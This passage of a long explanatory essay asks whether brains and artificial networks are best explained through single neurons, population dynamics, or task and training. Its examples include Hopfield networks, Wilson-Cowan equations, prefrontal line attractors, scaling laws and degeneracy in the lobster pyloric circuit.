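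No single unit stores the memory. All four follow the same rule, and unit 1 had the wrong value until signals from the other three corrected it. No single connection stores the memory either. The weight of +1 between units 1 and 3 specifies only that their values should match, which they do in eight of the 16 possible states. All six weights together narrow the 16 states to two, the stored pattern and its mirror image (−1, +1, −1, +1), which fits the weights equally well.

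A second memory makes it even harder to say where each memory is stored. Suppose the network also stores (+1, +1, −1, −1). Adding the two sets of products leaves four of the weights at zero and makes the other two, between units 1 and 4 and between units 2 and 3, −2. Each weight now combines both memories, and nobody could recover either pattern from one weight. Both patterns are still resting states, with an energy of −4. But if unit 1 of the first pattern flips, the outcome depends on whether unit 1 or unit 4 happens to update first. If unit 1 does, the network returns to the first memory. If unit 4 does, it flips too, and the network comes to rest in the second memory with every sign reversed.

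### How much the network can hold

Larger networks can store and repair more patterns. Hopfield found that a network of N units can store about 0.15N random patterns before errors become severe. With 100 units and five patterns, the stored patterns were almost always resting states. With 15 patterns, about half led to a resting state with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest led to quite different states.

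The limit arises because memories interfere with each other. When the network is in one of its stored states, that pattern pushes each unit towards the correct value with a strength of N/2, in Hopfield's version with 1 and 0. The other patterns push at random. Their pushes partly cancel, leaving noise with a typical size of √((n − 1)N/2), where n is the number of patterns. For 100 units and ten patterns, the correct push is 50 and the noise is about 21. The noise then overcomes the push in about 0.9% of units, which gives a memory roughly a 40% chance of having no errors at all. In Hopfield's simulations the figure was 60%. (Using +1 and −1 doubles the amount that the network can store at a given accuracy.)

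The storage capacity of 0.15N is a property of the whole network, and a single unit has no storage capacity of its own. If a network exceeds this limit and has no way of forgetting, all of its memories become irretrievable, not just the latest one. Hopfield found that restricting each weight to whole numbers from −3 to 3 was enough to prevent this in a network of 100 units, because new memories then gradually overwrote old ones.

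He also stored 500 patterns in 100 units, far too many for any of them to be a resting state. The network's initial response still usually distinguished a stored pattern from a new one, because more units switched at the start if the pattern was new. The activity of one unit would not reveal this difference, so another part of the brain could use it only by averaging over the group.

Most of these abilities survived changes to the parts. When Hopfield replaced every weight with its sign, nine patterns produced about as many errors as 12 had before. When he removed one direction of every two-way connection, errors increased but the network still came to rest. A second paper, *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (Hopfield, 1984), extended the collective results from two-state units to units whose output varies smoothly.

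### Who needs the energy?

A supporter of bottom-up modelling can rightly reply that this is all bottom-up. The energy follows from Hopfield's rule for single units in a few lines of algebra and is not an extra force acting on them, so the network's memory is a clear case of weak emergence.

But it does not follow that the description in terms of units is the useful one. Consider a network with one stored pattern, and define the overlap m as the average, over all units, of the unit's state multiplied by its value in the pattern. The overlap is 1 if every unit is right, 0 if half of them are wrong, and −1 in the mirror image. The energy then depends on nothing else:

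E = (N − N²m²)/2

For the four units in the example, m = 1 gives −6, and one wrong unit lowers m to ½, which gives 0. The number of possible states of a 1,000-unit network has 302 digits, but the network's overlap is a single number. If the overlap is clearly above zero, each unit will take its correct value at its next update, whichever units are wrong. Someone who simulated the 1,000 units without considering the overlap would see many of them change sign and then stop, and would have to run each starting state separately to find out where it led.

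Cessac and Samuelides argue that the mathematical tools that work for a single neuron, or for a few weakly connected ones, are of little help with a large, randomly connected network until mean-field equations replace it. Modelling the whole network can therefore require different mathematics as well as fewer variables.

The weakness of Hopfield's example is that its proof requires symmetric weights (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ), while real neurons often receive no connection back from the cells they signal to. Hopfield also tried 30 units with random, asymmetric weights. Most runs still ended in one of a few resting states, but some alternated between states and others wandered chaotically within a small region of state space. Such a network has no energy function of this simple kind. A collective law can be very useful where it exists, but an arbitrary network may not have one.

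### Equations for whole populations

Hopfield's description still has units underneath it. Another approach starts with the population. The best-known example is the Wilson-Cowan equations of 1972, which describe a patch of brain tissue containing two mixed populations of neurons, one excitatory and one inhibitory:

τ_E · dE/dt = −E + (1 − r_E · E) · S_E(aE − bI + P)

τ_I · dI/dt = −I + (1 − r_I · I) · S_I(cE − dI + Q)

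Here E is the proportion of excitatory cells firing at a given moment, no longer an energy, and I is the same proportion for inhibitory cells. The left side of each equation is the rate at which a population's activity changes, scaled by a time constant τ. Without input, the term −E makes activity die away, much as the leak returns a single neuron's voltage to rest.

The second bracket contains the average input to a cell. Excitatory cells excite each other (aE), inhibitory cells suppress them (−bI), and P arrives from outside the patch. In the second equation, c, d and Q play the same roles for the inhibitory cells. The function S gives the proportion of cells that this input would push past their thresholds. Thresholds vary between cells, so a growing input activates a few cells, then most of them, then nearly all. This makes the curve smooth and S-shaped, even if each cell is either firing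 or silent. The factor (1 − r_E · E) excludes cells that have just fired, because they need a short time to recover.

Like other mean-field models, the equations omit each cell's position and which cells are its neighbours, which is reasonable if the cells are close together and densely connected. The equations can still produce behaviour that is hard to see from descriptions of individual cells. Deriving population equations from single neurons is a separate problem.

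A simplified version without inhibition or recovery time shows how. It uses S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and an input of 8E − 4, where 8 is the strength with which the cells excite each other and 4 acts as a threshold. If 40% of the cells are active, S gives 31%, so activity falls until it reaches about 2%. If 60% are active, S gives 69%, so activity rises until it reaches about 98%. The population therefore has two stable levels. Because the active cells keep exciting each other, a brief input that takes activity past 50% will leave it at the high level after the input ends, which is a simple form of short-term memory.

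The full equations can also produce regular rhythms, even if no cell is rhythmic by itself. Excitatory cells drive the inhibitory cells, which suppress the excitatory cells and so lose their own drive, and then the cycle starts again. Inhibition also explained how the brain could be stable, which had puzzled theorists in the early 1960s who considered only excitation, because activity in their networks tended either to die out or to spread to every cell.

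### From neurons to populations in neuroscience

For most of the 20th century, neuroscientists treated the single neuron as the basic unit of brain function as well as of anatomy. In the 1880s the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal used a stain that coloured a few whole cells at a time, and argued that nervous tissue consists of separate cells. Later, fine electrodes let researchers record from individual cells. They found some that respond to very specific stimuli, such as cells in a frog's retina that respond to moving objects the size of a fly. It was natural to think that each cell had a job, and that the stimulus it responded to showed what the job was.

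Supporters of the population view suspect that the focus on single neurons is largely a result of recording methods, since researchers who can record from only one cell at a time tend to explain the brain in terms of individual cells. They point out that a typical excitatory cell in the cortex receives signals from thousands of others, and that most of these signals are weak, so few cells can matter much by themselves. They add that networks stay active without any stimulus, which is odd if each cell's function is to respond to one. However, experimenters have changed an animal's behaviour by stimulating a single neuron, so one cell can sometimes matter.

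Testing one neuron at a time can be as misleading as recording one at a time. *Not playing around*, an essay in The Transmitter that favours very small models, describes a study of an artificial network with a single neuron between its input and output. Even in this network, silencing one neuron or connection at a time gave an inaccurate picture of how the network worked, so the researchers had to silence different combinations. Boyden and Körding face the same difficulty with the worm.

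Some neuroscientists and philosophers now distinguish a Sherringtonian from a Hopfieldian view of the brain. Charles Sherrington explained reflexes by tracing signals from cell to cell, and on the Sherringtonian view the same approach will explain thinking. A standard example is how a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving. Cells in one visual area respond to particular directions of motion and pass signals to cells in the parietal cortex. The parietal cells fire faster as evidence accumulates, and when their firing rate is high enough the monkey moves its eyes.

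On the Hopfieldian view, the main explanation lies in the state of a whole population of neurons and how that state changes. The state can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron's firing rate. Remembering or deciding is then a movement of the point through this space. The identity and wiring of the neurons still matter, but their role is to explain how a brain comes to have such a space.

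Some who hold this view add that only populations of neurons can explain thought, because a thought is about something and can occur when that thing is absent, as when somebody plans a flight with no aeroplane in sight. This seems too strong, because a pattern of activity across 1,000 neurons can be as closely tied to a stimulus as the firing of one. Researchers would need the same kind of evidence in both cases to show that the activity represented an absent aeroplane.

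### A decision as a path

The population view is most persuasive when it explains neurons whose activity seems to make no sense individually. *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) describes two macaques that had learned to judge either the main direction of movement or the main colour of a cloud of moving red and green dots. A cue indicated which to report, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. Motion and colour often favoured different targets, so the monkey had to use one and ignore the other. During the task, the team recorded from neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a region at the front of the brain that helps to choose eye movements.

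The neurons were confusing when examined one at a time. A typical cell's firing depended on the monkey's upcoming choice, the motion, the colour and the cue, in proportions that differed from cell to cell. Mante and colleagues found some cells that depended on only one of these variables, but these cells were at one end of a continuum and did not form a separate group.

Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* explains that it usually involves more than adding influences, and that how each neuron combines them matters. For example, the three-unit network described earlier works only because one of its units responds to the combination of both inputs. A population of cells that each responded to one thing, or to simple sums, would be much less useful to whatever reads its activity. The properties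 of single neurons are therefore still relevant in the population view.

The team pooled 388 recordings of single neurons with 1,014 in which the electrode picked up several neurons at once. They treated the average firing rates at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension per recording. They kept the 12 directions in which activity varied most. Within the smaller space defined by those 12, they found four directions along which activity followed the choice, the motion, the colour and the cue, respectively.

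The activity now looked orderly. Once the dots appeared, the point moved steadily along the choice direction, opposite ways for the two targets. It also moved out along the motion and colour directions, further when the evidence was stronger, and had moved back along them by the time the dots disappeared.

These paths contradicted a common theory of attention, in which the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches the area that makes the decision. Strong motion pushed the point further along the motion direction when the monkey was judging colour than moderate motion did when it was judging motion. The irrelevant motion information had therefore reached the prefrontal cortex, but something there left it with almost no effect on the choice.

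To find out what this could be, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial network of interconnected units on a similar task. They specified the answers it should give but not how to reach them. The trained network produced paths much like the monkeys', and the team could examine all of it. For each cue, they found a row of states, called a line attractor, in which the network would rest if nothing disturbed it. The network's position along this row recorded the evidence so far.

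If the line is drawn from west to east, with one choice at each end, a burst of motion evidence pushes the network off it to the north-east. When the cue is for motion, the network slides back to the south-east and rejoins the line further east. When the cue is for colour, it slides back to the south-west and rejoins the line where it started, so the same push has no lasting effect. Mante and colleagues describe this with a "selection vector", a direction that changes with the cue. The network always slides back at right angles to this vector, so only the part of a push that lies along the vector changes where the network ends up on the line.

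The line attractor and the selection vector are properties of the network rather than of any one neuron. Together they give a short explanation of how the same information can matter in one situation and not in another, which was hard to see from the 1,402 individual responses. This is one of the best examples of what a population description can do.

The evidence from the monkeys fits the account imperfectly. In one monkey, the colour signal was so similar to the choice signal that the team could neither accept nor reject early filtering of colour. In the artificial network, the paths stayed away from the line for as long as the evidence lasted, whereas the monkeys' paths returned to it earlier. The team also recorded most of the neurons in separate sessions, so the paths are averages across many days, and a monkey's brain activity may not have followed any of them on a particular trial.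 The averages were consistent, though, as paths calculated from half of the trials accounted for 94% of the variation in paths from the other half.

The analysis may also have found four simple directions because the researchers looked for them in a task with four simple variables. The Transmitter notes that networks of one to four neurons can solve many of the decision tasks that laboratories use, so a simple path of activity may reflect the task as much as the brain. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, used a new method to find the relevant directions and saw an early phase of steady accumulation followed by a phase in which the activity rotated.

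### Summary or mechanism?

A critic could accept all of these results and still object that a path through population activity is only a summary of the data. A graph of unemployment summarises what happened to millions of people, but it doesn't explain why any of them lost their jobs. Similarly, a path shows how the activity changed but doesn't explain why. Mante and colleagues found their mechanism in an artificial network, and a monkey's brain might produce similar paths by a different mechanism.

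Later work has shown that this difficulty is real. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models directly to activity recorded from monkeys doing this kind of task and found two mechanisms that matched it equally well. Either the cue changes how the prefrontal network responds to its input, as in the 2013 account, or it slightly changes the input itself. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* cites a theoretical analysis, prompted by experiments on rats, that had also concluded that existing recordings could not distinguish the two kinds of mechanism.

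The critic is therefore right that a good description of the population can leave its mechanism undecided. But this is little reason to start from single neurons instead, because both candidate mechanisms are claims about whole populations, and a better list of what each prefrontal cell responds to would not by itself decide between them. Measuring the signals that enter the prefrontal cortex would help more. Mante and colleagues recorded from a motion-sensitive visual area in one of their monkeys and found no consistent sign that the cue changed firing rates there. Two other studies of similar tasks found none either. These results count against the second mechanism, though not decisively, because it needs only subtle changes in the input, and the recordings may have been too coarse to detect them.

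## The case for explaining a network by its task and its training

Mante and colleagues found the line attractor in their artificial network after training; they had not designed it. So one way to explain why the network works as it does is to describe its task and training, leaving out the units and the paths of their activity. People who hold the third view think this is the best short explanation of most networks, including brains, which evolution and learning have shaped.

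### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr made the classic argument for starting with the task. He thought that understanding any machine that processes information requires answering questions at three levels.

The top level covers what problem the machine solves and why it is the right problem. A shop till adds up prices. Addition suits the job because buying nothing should cost nothing, and the bill shouldn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether the customer pays for them in one batch or two. The middle level is the algorithm, including how the machine represents its information. A till that stores decimal digits needs different rules for carrying from one that stores binary digits. The bottom level is the physical realisation, which might be gears, transistors or neurons.

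Many algorithms can solve the same problem, and many kinds of hardware can run the same algorithm. Marr therefore thought neurons were a bad place to start. He compared studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers, because the structure of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

The comparison with feathers and flight is a good argument against studying only neurons, but it works partly because everyone knows what wings are for. The function of a patch of prefrontal cortex is much less obvious, and a researcher who guesses it wrong will look for an algorithm that the patch doesn't use.

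### From functions down to spiking neurons

Spaun, a brain model that Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada published in 2012, is an example of building in Marr's order. It has 2.5 million simulated spiking neurons, an eye that takes in small images, and an arm that draws its answers. It performs eight tasks, including copying a handwritten digit, repeating a list, counting and completing a pattern, without any changes to the model between tasks.

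The designers first broke the tasks down into functions, such as recognising a digit or holding a list in memory, and assigned these to brain regions. Each group of neurons represents a short list of numbers. Neuron i has a preferred direction eᵢ in the space of such lists, and fires faster the more closely the current list points that way. A weighted sum of the group's firing rates recovers the list. Other weights recover a function of it, such as its square. The designers calculate the weights dⱼ that make the error smallest, and then set the connection to neuron i in the next group from neuron j in this one:

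wᵢⱼ = eᵢ · dⱼ

(The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the formula omits a scaling factor.) Spaun's connections follow from what each circuit is supposed to do, whereas Blue Brain's came from anatomy.

Spaun recalls the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, as people do. The rat circuit that Markram and colleagues built had about 80 times fewer neurons, modelled in far more detail, but it performed no task. However, Eliasmith's team chose Spaun's algorithms, so its success shows only that spiking neurons could work this way. Spaun also can't learn an entirely new kind of task on its own.

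### A short recipe for a long list of weights

Spaun's designers had to think of every function themselves, which is impractical for tasks such as recognising ordinary objects or playing the board game Go. Engineers have instead trained networks to do these tasks. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights. Anyone who has taken a course in the subject can understand the code, but nobody can say how the weights distinguish a cat from a dog, even though every weight can be read.

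They think this is because what the network has learned can't be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for Go. It has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ plausible games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options for each, so an insight that eliminated half would hardly help. Engineers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken networks are unreadable.

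The world is full of arbitrary facts. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A system with knowledge of balloons has to store such facts, and a person knows about roughly 30,000 categories of object.

Lillicrap and Kording use the same argument against collective variables. Temperature can summarise a gas because the atoms are identical and the effects of past events on them soon fade. But each brain cell may be unique, and its connections may reflect events as far back as the animal's birth. They allow that a compact model might predict something like eye movements, but conclude that no compact model of the brain's activity could do what a brain does in a complicated world.

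They advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work. Human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits of information, far fewer than the number of connections in the brain, so it cannot specify each connection. Genes can specify cell types, large-scale anatomy and rules for learning, which might all be simple enough to understand.

Konrad Kording (also spelled Körding) had earlier helped to test neuroscientists' methods on a microprocessor, and he later proposed, with Boyden, to measure every neuron in a worm. That proposal is compatible with explaining a network by its task and training if a worm inherits most of its wiring and learns little, but the two approaches would conflict for a human brain.

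The argument's weak point is that the recipe is short only because it leaves out the data. Without the photographs, 100 lines of code do not produce a network that recognises cats. Lillicrap and Kording accept this, and divide the explanation into principles and data, of which people can communicate only the principles. But many questions about a trained network are about what it learned from the data. For example, the learning rule explains little about why the network mistook a particular dog for a cat.

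### From a task to the response of one neuron

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that a network's task and learning rule, together with its architecture and a few facts of biology, can often explain what its single neurons respond to. The most useful facts are that a neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and that both firing and strong connections use energy. Whittington and Dorrell suspect that ion channels, dendrites and glia mostly keep the brain's algorithm running without determining which algorithm it is. The chemistry of silicon is similarly vital to a computer but doesn't restrict which programs it can run, whereas the size of its memory does.

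One of their examples adds a third input to the problem that the three-unit network solved earlier. The first two inputs are each 1 (on) or −1 (off), and the network must answer −1 if exactly one of them is on, and 1 otherwise. The third input is Δ when the answer is 1 and −Δ when the answer is −1, so it reveals the answer, but only faintly if Δ is small. The hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the output, turn negative totals into zero.

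One solution ignores the first two inputs and amplifies the hint. It needs two hidden units, one for positive hints and one for negative. If α is the size of the weight into each unit and β the size of the weight out, the answer is right when αβΔ = 1. Suppose that the cost of a network is the sum of its squared weights, here 2(α² + β²). This is lowest when α and β both equal 1/√Δ, which gives

cost of using the hint = 4/Δ

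The other solution has four hidden units, one for each possible set of inputs. Each unit's incoming weights line up with its own set, so it responds to that one and no other. By Pythagoras, each set of inputs has length √(2 + Δ²), and the same calculation gives

cost of using one unit per case = 8/√(2 + Δ²)

With Δ = 0.5, using the hint has a cost of 8 and using one unit per case has a cost of 5.3. With Δ = 1, the costs are 4 and 4.6. They are equal when Δ is √(2/3), or about 0.82. Each unit in the lower-cost network responds to one case when Δ is below that value and to two when it is above. A researcher who recorded from a single unit could therefore tell which algorithm the network was using.

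The calculation compares only two solutions. Earlier work on the same task found the same crossover point by calculating which solution a network learns faster, so we can't tell from the crossover whether energy or learning speed is responsible. Both explanations, however, start with the task and work down to what one unit responds to.

Whittington and Dorrell also cite evidence from larger artificial networks, whose units came to resemble neurons in visual, auditory and prefrontal areas after training on tasks. Some networks that learned to track their own position developed the same mechanism that experimenters had found in the fly's internal compass. A model of the fly's visual system was also trained on a task, but it started from the fly's real wiring. Even so, Whittington and Dorrell describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated", and say that researchers often don't know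 what the task is for vision.

### Laws of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want to develop a mathematical science of neural network training, which they call learning mechanics. An artificial network's architecture, data, objective and learning rule are explicit, and researchers can record every weight at every step of training. But hundreds of billions of weights affect each other, and Simon and colleagues consider it all but hopeless to follow them individually in a practical system. They instead look for laws about aggregate quantities, which average over many weights or many examples.

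The theory already has some cases that mathematicians can solve exactly. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks without nonlinearities. Such a network can compute only weighted sums, but the way it learns is still complicated. In the smallest case, one input reaches the output through one hidden neuron, with a weight a before the neuron and b after it. The output is then ab times the input. If the correct multiple is s, training reduces the squared error (s − ab)² by adjusting both weights:

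τ · da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ · db/dt = a(s − ab)

The time constant τ is larger if training takes smaller steps. Each weight changes in proportion to the other, because adjusting a hardly affects the output while b is small. If the two start out small and equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow while u is near zero, fastest when u is halfway to s, and slow again as u approaches s. The error therefore stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

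In a larger network, under suitable starting conditions, the same equation applies separately to each independent relationship between inputs and outputs, with s as the strength of that relationship in the data. Suppose one relationship has a strength of 3 and another a strength of 1, and u starts at 0.001 for both. The network half-learns the stronger one after 1.3τ, when it has learned 1.4% of the weaker one. It half-learns the weaker one after 3.5τ.

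Saxe and colleagues tested this on 32 items related like the branches of a family tree, with 1,000 features each. A network with ordinary nonlinearities followed roughly the same curves, though they warn that the match probably depends on the problem. As with Hopfield's energy, the law follows from a rule for the individual parts but does not describe them. In a large network, u combines the effects of all the hidden neurons.

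Other laws come from experiments. One concerns sharpness, which measures how strongly the error curves in its most curved direction as the weights change. When a network learns from all of its data at every step, the sharpness typically rises and then hovers near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, this limit is 200. The 2 comes from how the steps behave near the bottom of a smooth valley in the error. If the valley has curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ. When λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1 and every step overshoots by more than the last.

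Small details of the training recipe can also determine what happens to the neurons. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 hidden units learned to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, the weights of its units grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the error still fell. The training recipe explains this difference, which a description of the task alone would not.

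### Scaling laws

The best-known laws of this kind predict how well a language model will perform from its size and the amount of training. The measure of performance is loss, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the text that came next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss follows a power law in the number of weights, the amount of data and the amount of computing. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The width and depth of the network made little difference within a wide range.

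In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a corresponding fixed factor. If making a model ten times larger lowered the loss from 3.00 to 2.70, another tenfold increase would lower it to 2.43, a drop of 0.27 compared with 0.30 the first time.

A later formula, from 2022, combines size and data:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and researchers fit the other five values to experimental results. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains that E is the loss even an ideal model would have, because text is never completely predictable. The second term is the penalty for limited network size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. An engineer can use such a formula to divide a budget between a larger model and more text without knowing what any individual neuron does.

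Scaling laws predict a network's loss but do little to explain it. Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why loss follows a power law, and that no theory can reliably predict the exponents from the data and the architecture.

Recent data from OpenAI show another limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code, measured after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by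 about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If models and their training had kept growing at a steady percentage rate, standard scaling laws would have predicted a gradual slowdown.

One explanation, suggested by the pseudonymous LessWrong forum writer gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, the scaling laws could still be correct, because they relate loss to model size, data and computing, not to time. But using them to forecast progress also requires knowing how much a company will spend and what its researchers will discover.

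Loss is also an incomplete summary of what a model can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from the same records that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not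 depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to describe a whole network with one number, but less so for the view that training explains a network, because reinforcement learning is part of the training.

### Same recipe, different networks

A more serious objection is that two networks with the same task and training recipe can differ inside. Suppose a network has to pass two numbers, x and y, through two hidden neurons. In one network, the first neuron carries x and the second carries y. In another, the first carries 0.8x − 0.6y and the second carries 0.6x + 0.8y. The second network can recover x by adding 0.8 times its first neuron's value to 0.6 times its second's, and y in a similar way. The two networks give identical outputs, and their weights have the same total size. But a researcher who recorded from the first neuron would find that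 it responded only to x in one network and to a mixture of x and y in the other.

The equation that Saxe and colleagues solved gives the same learning curve for networks that differ only by a rotation of their hidden neurons, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

Whittington and Dorrell reply that biology removes much of this freedom. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for simple networks. If x and y vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, a neuron that carries only x needs a baseline firing rate of 1 to avoid going negative. A neuron that carries 0.8x − 0.6y needs a baseline of 1.4, because that signal can drop to −1.4. The two signals have the same variance, so they are equally strong, but the average squared firing rate is 1.33 for the first neuron and 2.29 for the second. If energy use is proportional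 to this quantity, the mixed neuron uses 72% more.

Whittington and colleagues use this to explain why rodents have some cells that track location and others that track the direction and distance to objects. They predict that separate cells will track location and objects when objects move between settings, and that the same cells will track both when objects always stay in the same places. In the artificial networks they trained, mixed cells reappeared when they removed any one of their constraints.

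This is a good reply to the rotation part of the objection, but it doesn't establish which neuron carries x and which carries y. That doesn't matter for explaining why such cells exist, but it matters to a surgeon about to remove one. The proof also assumes that the network is linear and that the two quantities are independent, and nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model.

A supporter could add the random starting weights and the order of the training examples to the recipe. On a computer that always repeats its calculations exactly, the recipe would then determine every weight in the finished network. But in general the only known way to find those weights is to run the training, and someone would still have to examine the trained network to find out how it works. Simon and colleagues accept this division of labour. They compare learning mechanics to physics and the study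 of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and expect the two to help each other.

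## Does collective behaviour depend on the details of single neurons?

Two artificial networks can give identical outputs even when their hidden neurons respond to different things. Nervous systems may also be able to produce the same behaviour using neurons with different properties. Some of the best evidence comes from a small cluster of neurons that drives the muscles of the lobster's stomach.

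In the pyloric rhythm, one of the patterns produced by the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion, three types of neuron fire in bursts about every 1.5 seconds, always in the same order. A pacemaker group fires first, then a neuron called LP, then a group called PY. The synapses between them are all inhibitory, so the pacemaker silences LP and PY, which fire as they recover.

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder investigated how precisely a lobster's neurons and synapses must be tuned to produce this rhythm. Their model had one neuron of each type and seven synapses. They made five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with a different mix of ion channels. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance). A synapse at the maximum is strong enough to hold the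 receiving neuron's voltage almost still. They simulated all 20,250,000 circuits that can be made by combining the 150 sets of neurons with the 135,000 sets of synapses.

About 4 million circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. To find circuits whose rhythm resembled a real lobster's, the team recorded the rhythm in 99 lobsters and measured 15 of its features, such as the length of each burst. They kept the 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the original set, that fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on all 15 features.

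These circuits had little else in common. All 150 sets of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. In one pair of circuits with very similar rhythms, every conductance the team compared differed by at least a factor of three. Even among the 633 circuits that came within 10% of one chosen circuit on all 15 features, most synapses covered the full range. Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that many different settings of the parts produce the same behaviour of the whole.

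The details still matter despite this degeneracy. Almost 98% of the circuits failed, and circuits with identical synapses could produce very different rhythms if their neurons differed. A few details mattered by themselves. The synapse from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits (it is weak in real animals too), and the speed of the rhythm depended largely on the pacemaker. But most details mattered only in combination. For example, PY fired before LP in some circuits because the pacemaker inhibited LP mainly through a slow synapse and PY mainly through a fast one, although each of those synapse strengths also occurs in circuits that work.

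A search through possible circuits can't show that real lobsters use them, and *Models wagging the dog*, by Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, disputes the inference from possible circuits to real ones. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the conductances of the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals, so real circuits do seem to vary a good deal. But they also point out that a real circuit must keep working when chemicals in the nervous system alter its neurons and synapses, which could rule out many of the 452,516 circuits.

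Degeneracy also appears in other models of this circuit. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of model circuits whose neurons all fired in the same order, although seven of the circuits' 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that, in an extended version of the model that Prinz and colleagues used, the rhythm survives changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own conductances.

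### Why an average neuron can fail

Experimenters can rarely measure everything in one animal, so modellers often average measurements from many, a practice that degeneracy undermines. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) tested this practice in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, using a model of a single neuron with five voltage-dependent conductances. They varied the conductances at random, then averaged the values from the versions that fired one spike per burst. A neuron built from these averages fired three spikes per burst.

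An invented example with two conductances shows how this can happen. Suppose that a neuron works only if the product of the two is between 25 and 35. One animal has conductances of 3 and 10, and another has 10 and 3. Both products are 30, so both neurons work. A neuron with the average conductances, 6.5 and 6.5, has a product of about 42 and fails. The combinations that work lie along a curved band, and their average can easily fall outside it. Measuring more animals would not fix this, because it would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

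This is a good argument for Boyden and Körding's plan to take all their measurements from the same worm, and a reason for caution about any model that combines data from many animals, as Markram's rat cortex did. It is also somewhat encouraging for people who prefer to start from the behaviour of the network. Prinz and colleagues suggest that animals may regulate the performance of the whole circuit rather than the value of each conductance. If so, the rhythm is a better-defined target for a model than any of the parts.

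### Weak pairs, strong groups

The lobster's circuit is small enough that researchers can simulate every version of it. For larger groups of neurons, they can ask how much they need to know about the parts to predict the patterns the group produces.

Schneidman, Berry and colleagues, in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), recorded from 40 ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina, in a salamander retina responding to films of natural scenes. They divided time into windows of 20 milliseconds, in which each cell either fired or stayed silent. Correlations between pairs of cells were weak, with 90% of them between −0.02 and 0.1 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It would seem reasonable to anyone who looked at only two cells at a time to treat them as independent.

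The assumption of independence fails badly for the whole group. If the cells were independent, ten of the 40 would fire in the same window about once every three weeks, but this happened several times a minute. In a group of ten cells, one exact pattern occurred once a minute, although independent cells would produce it once in three years. Another occurred three times in an hour instead of the expected once every three seconds.

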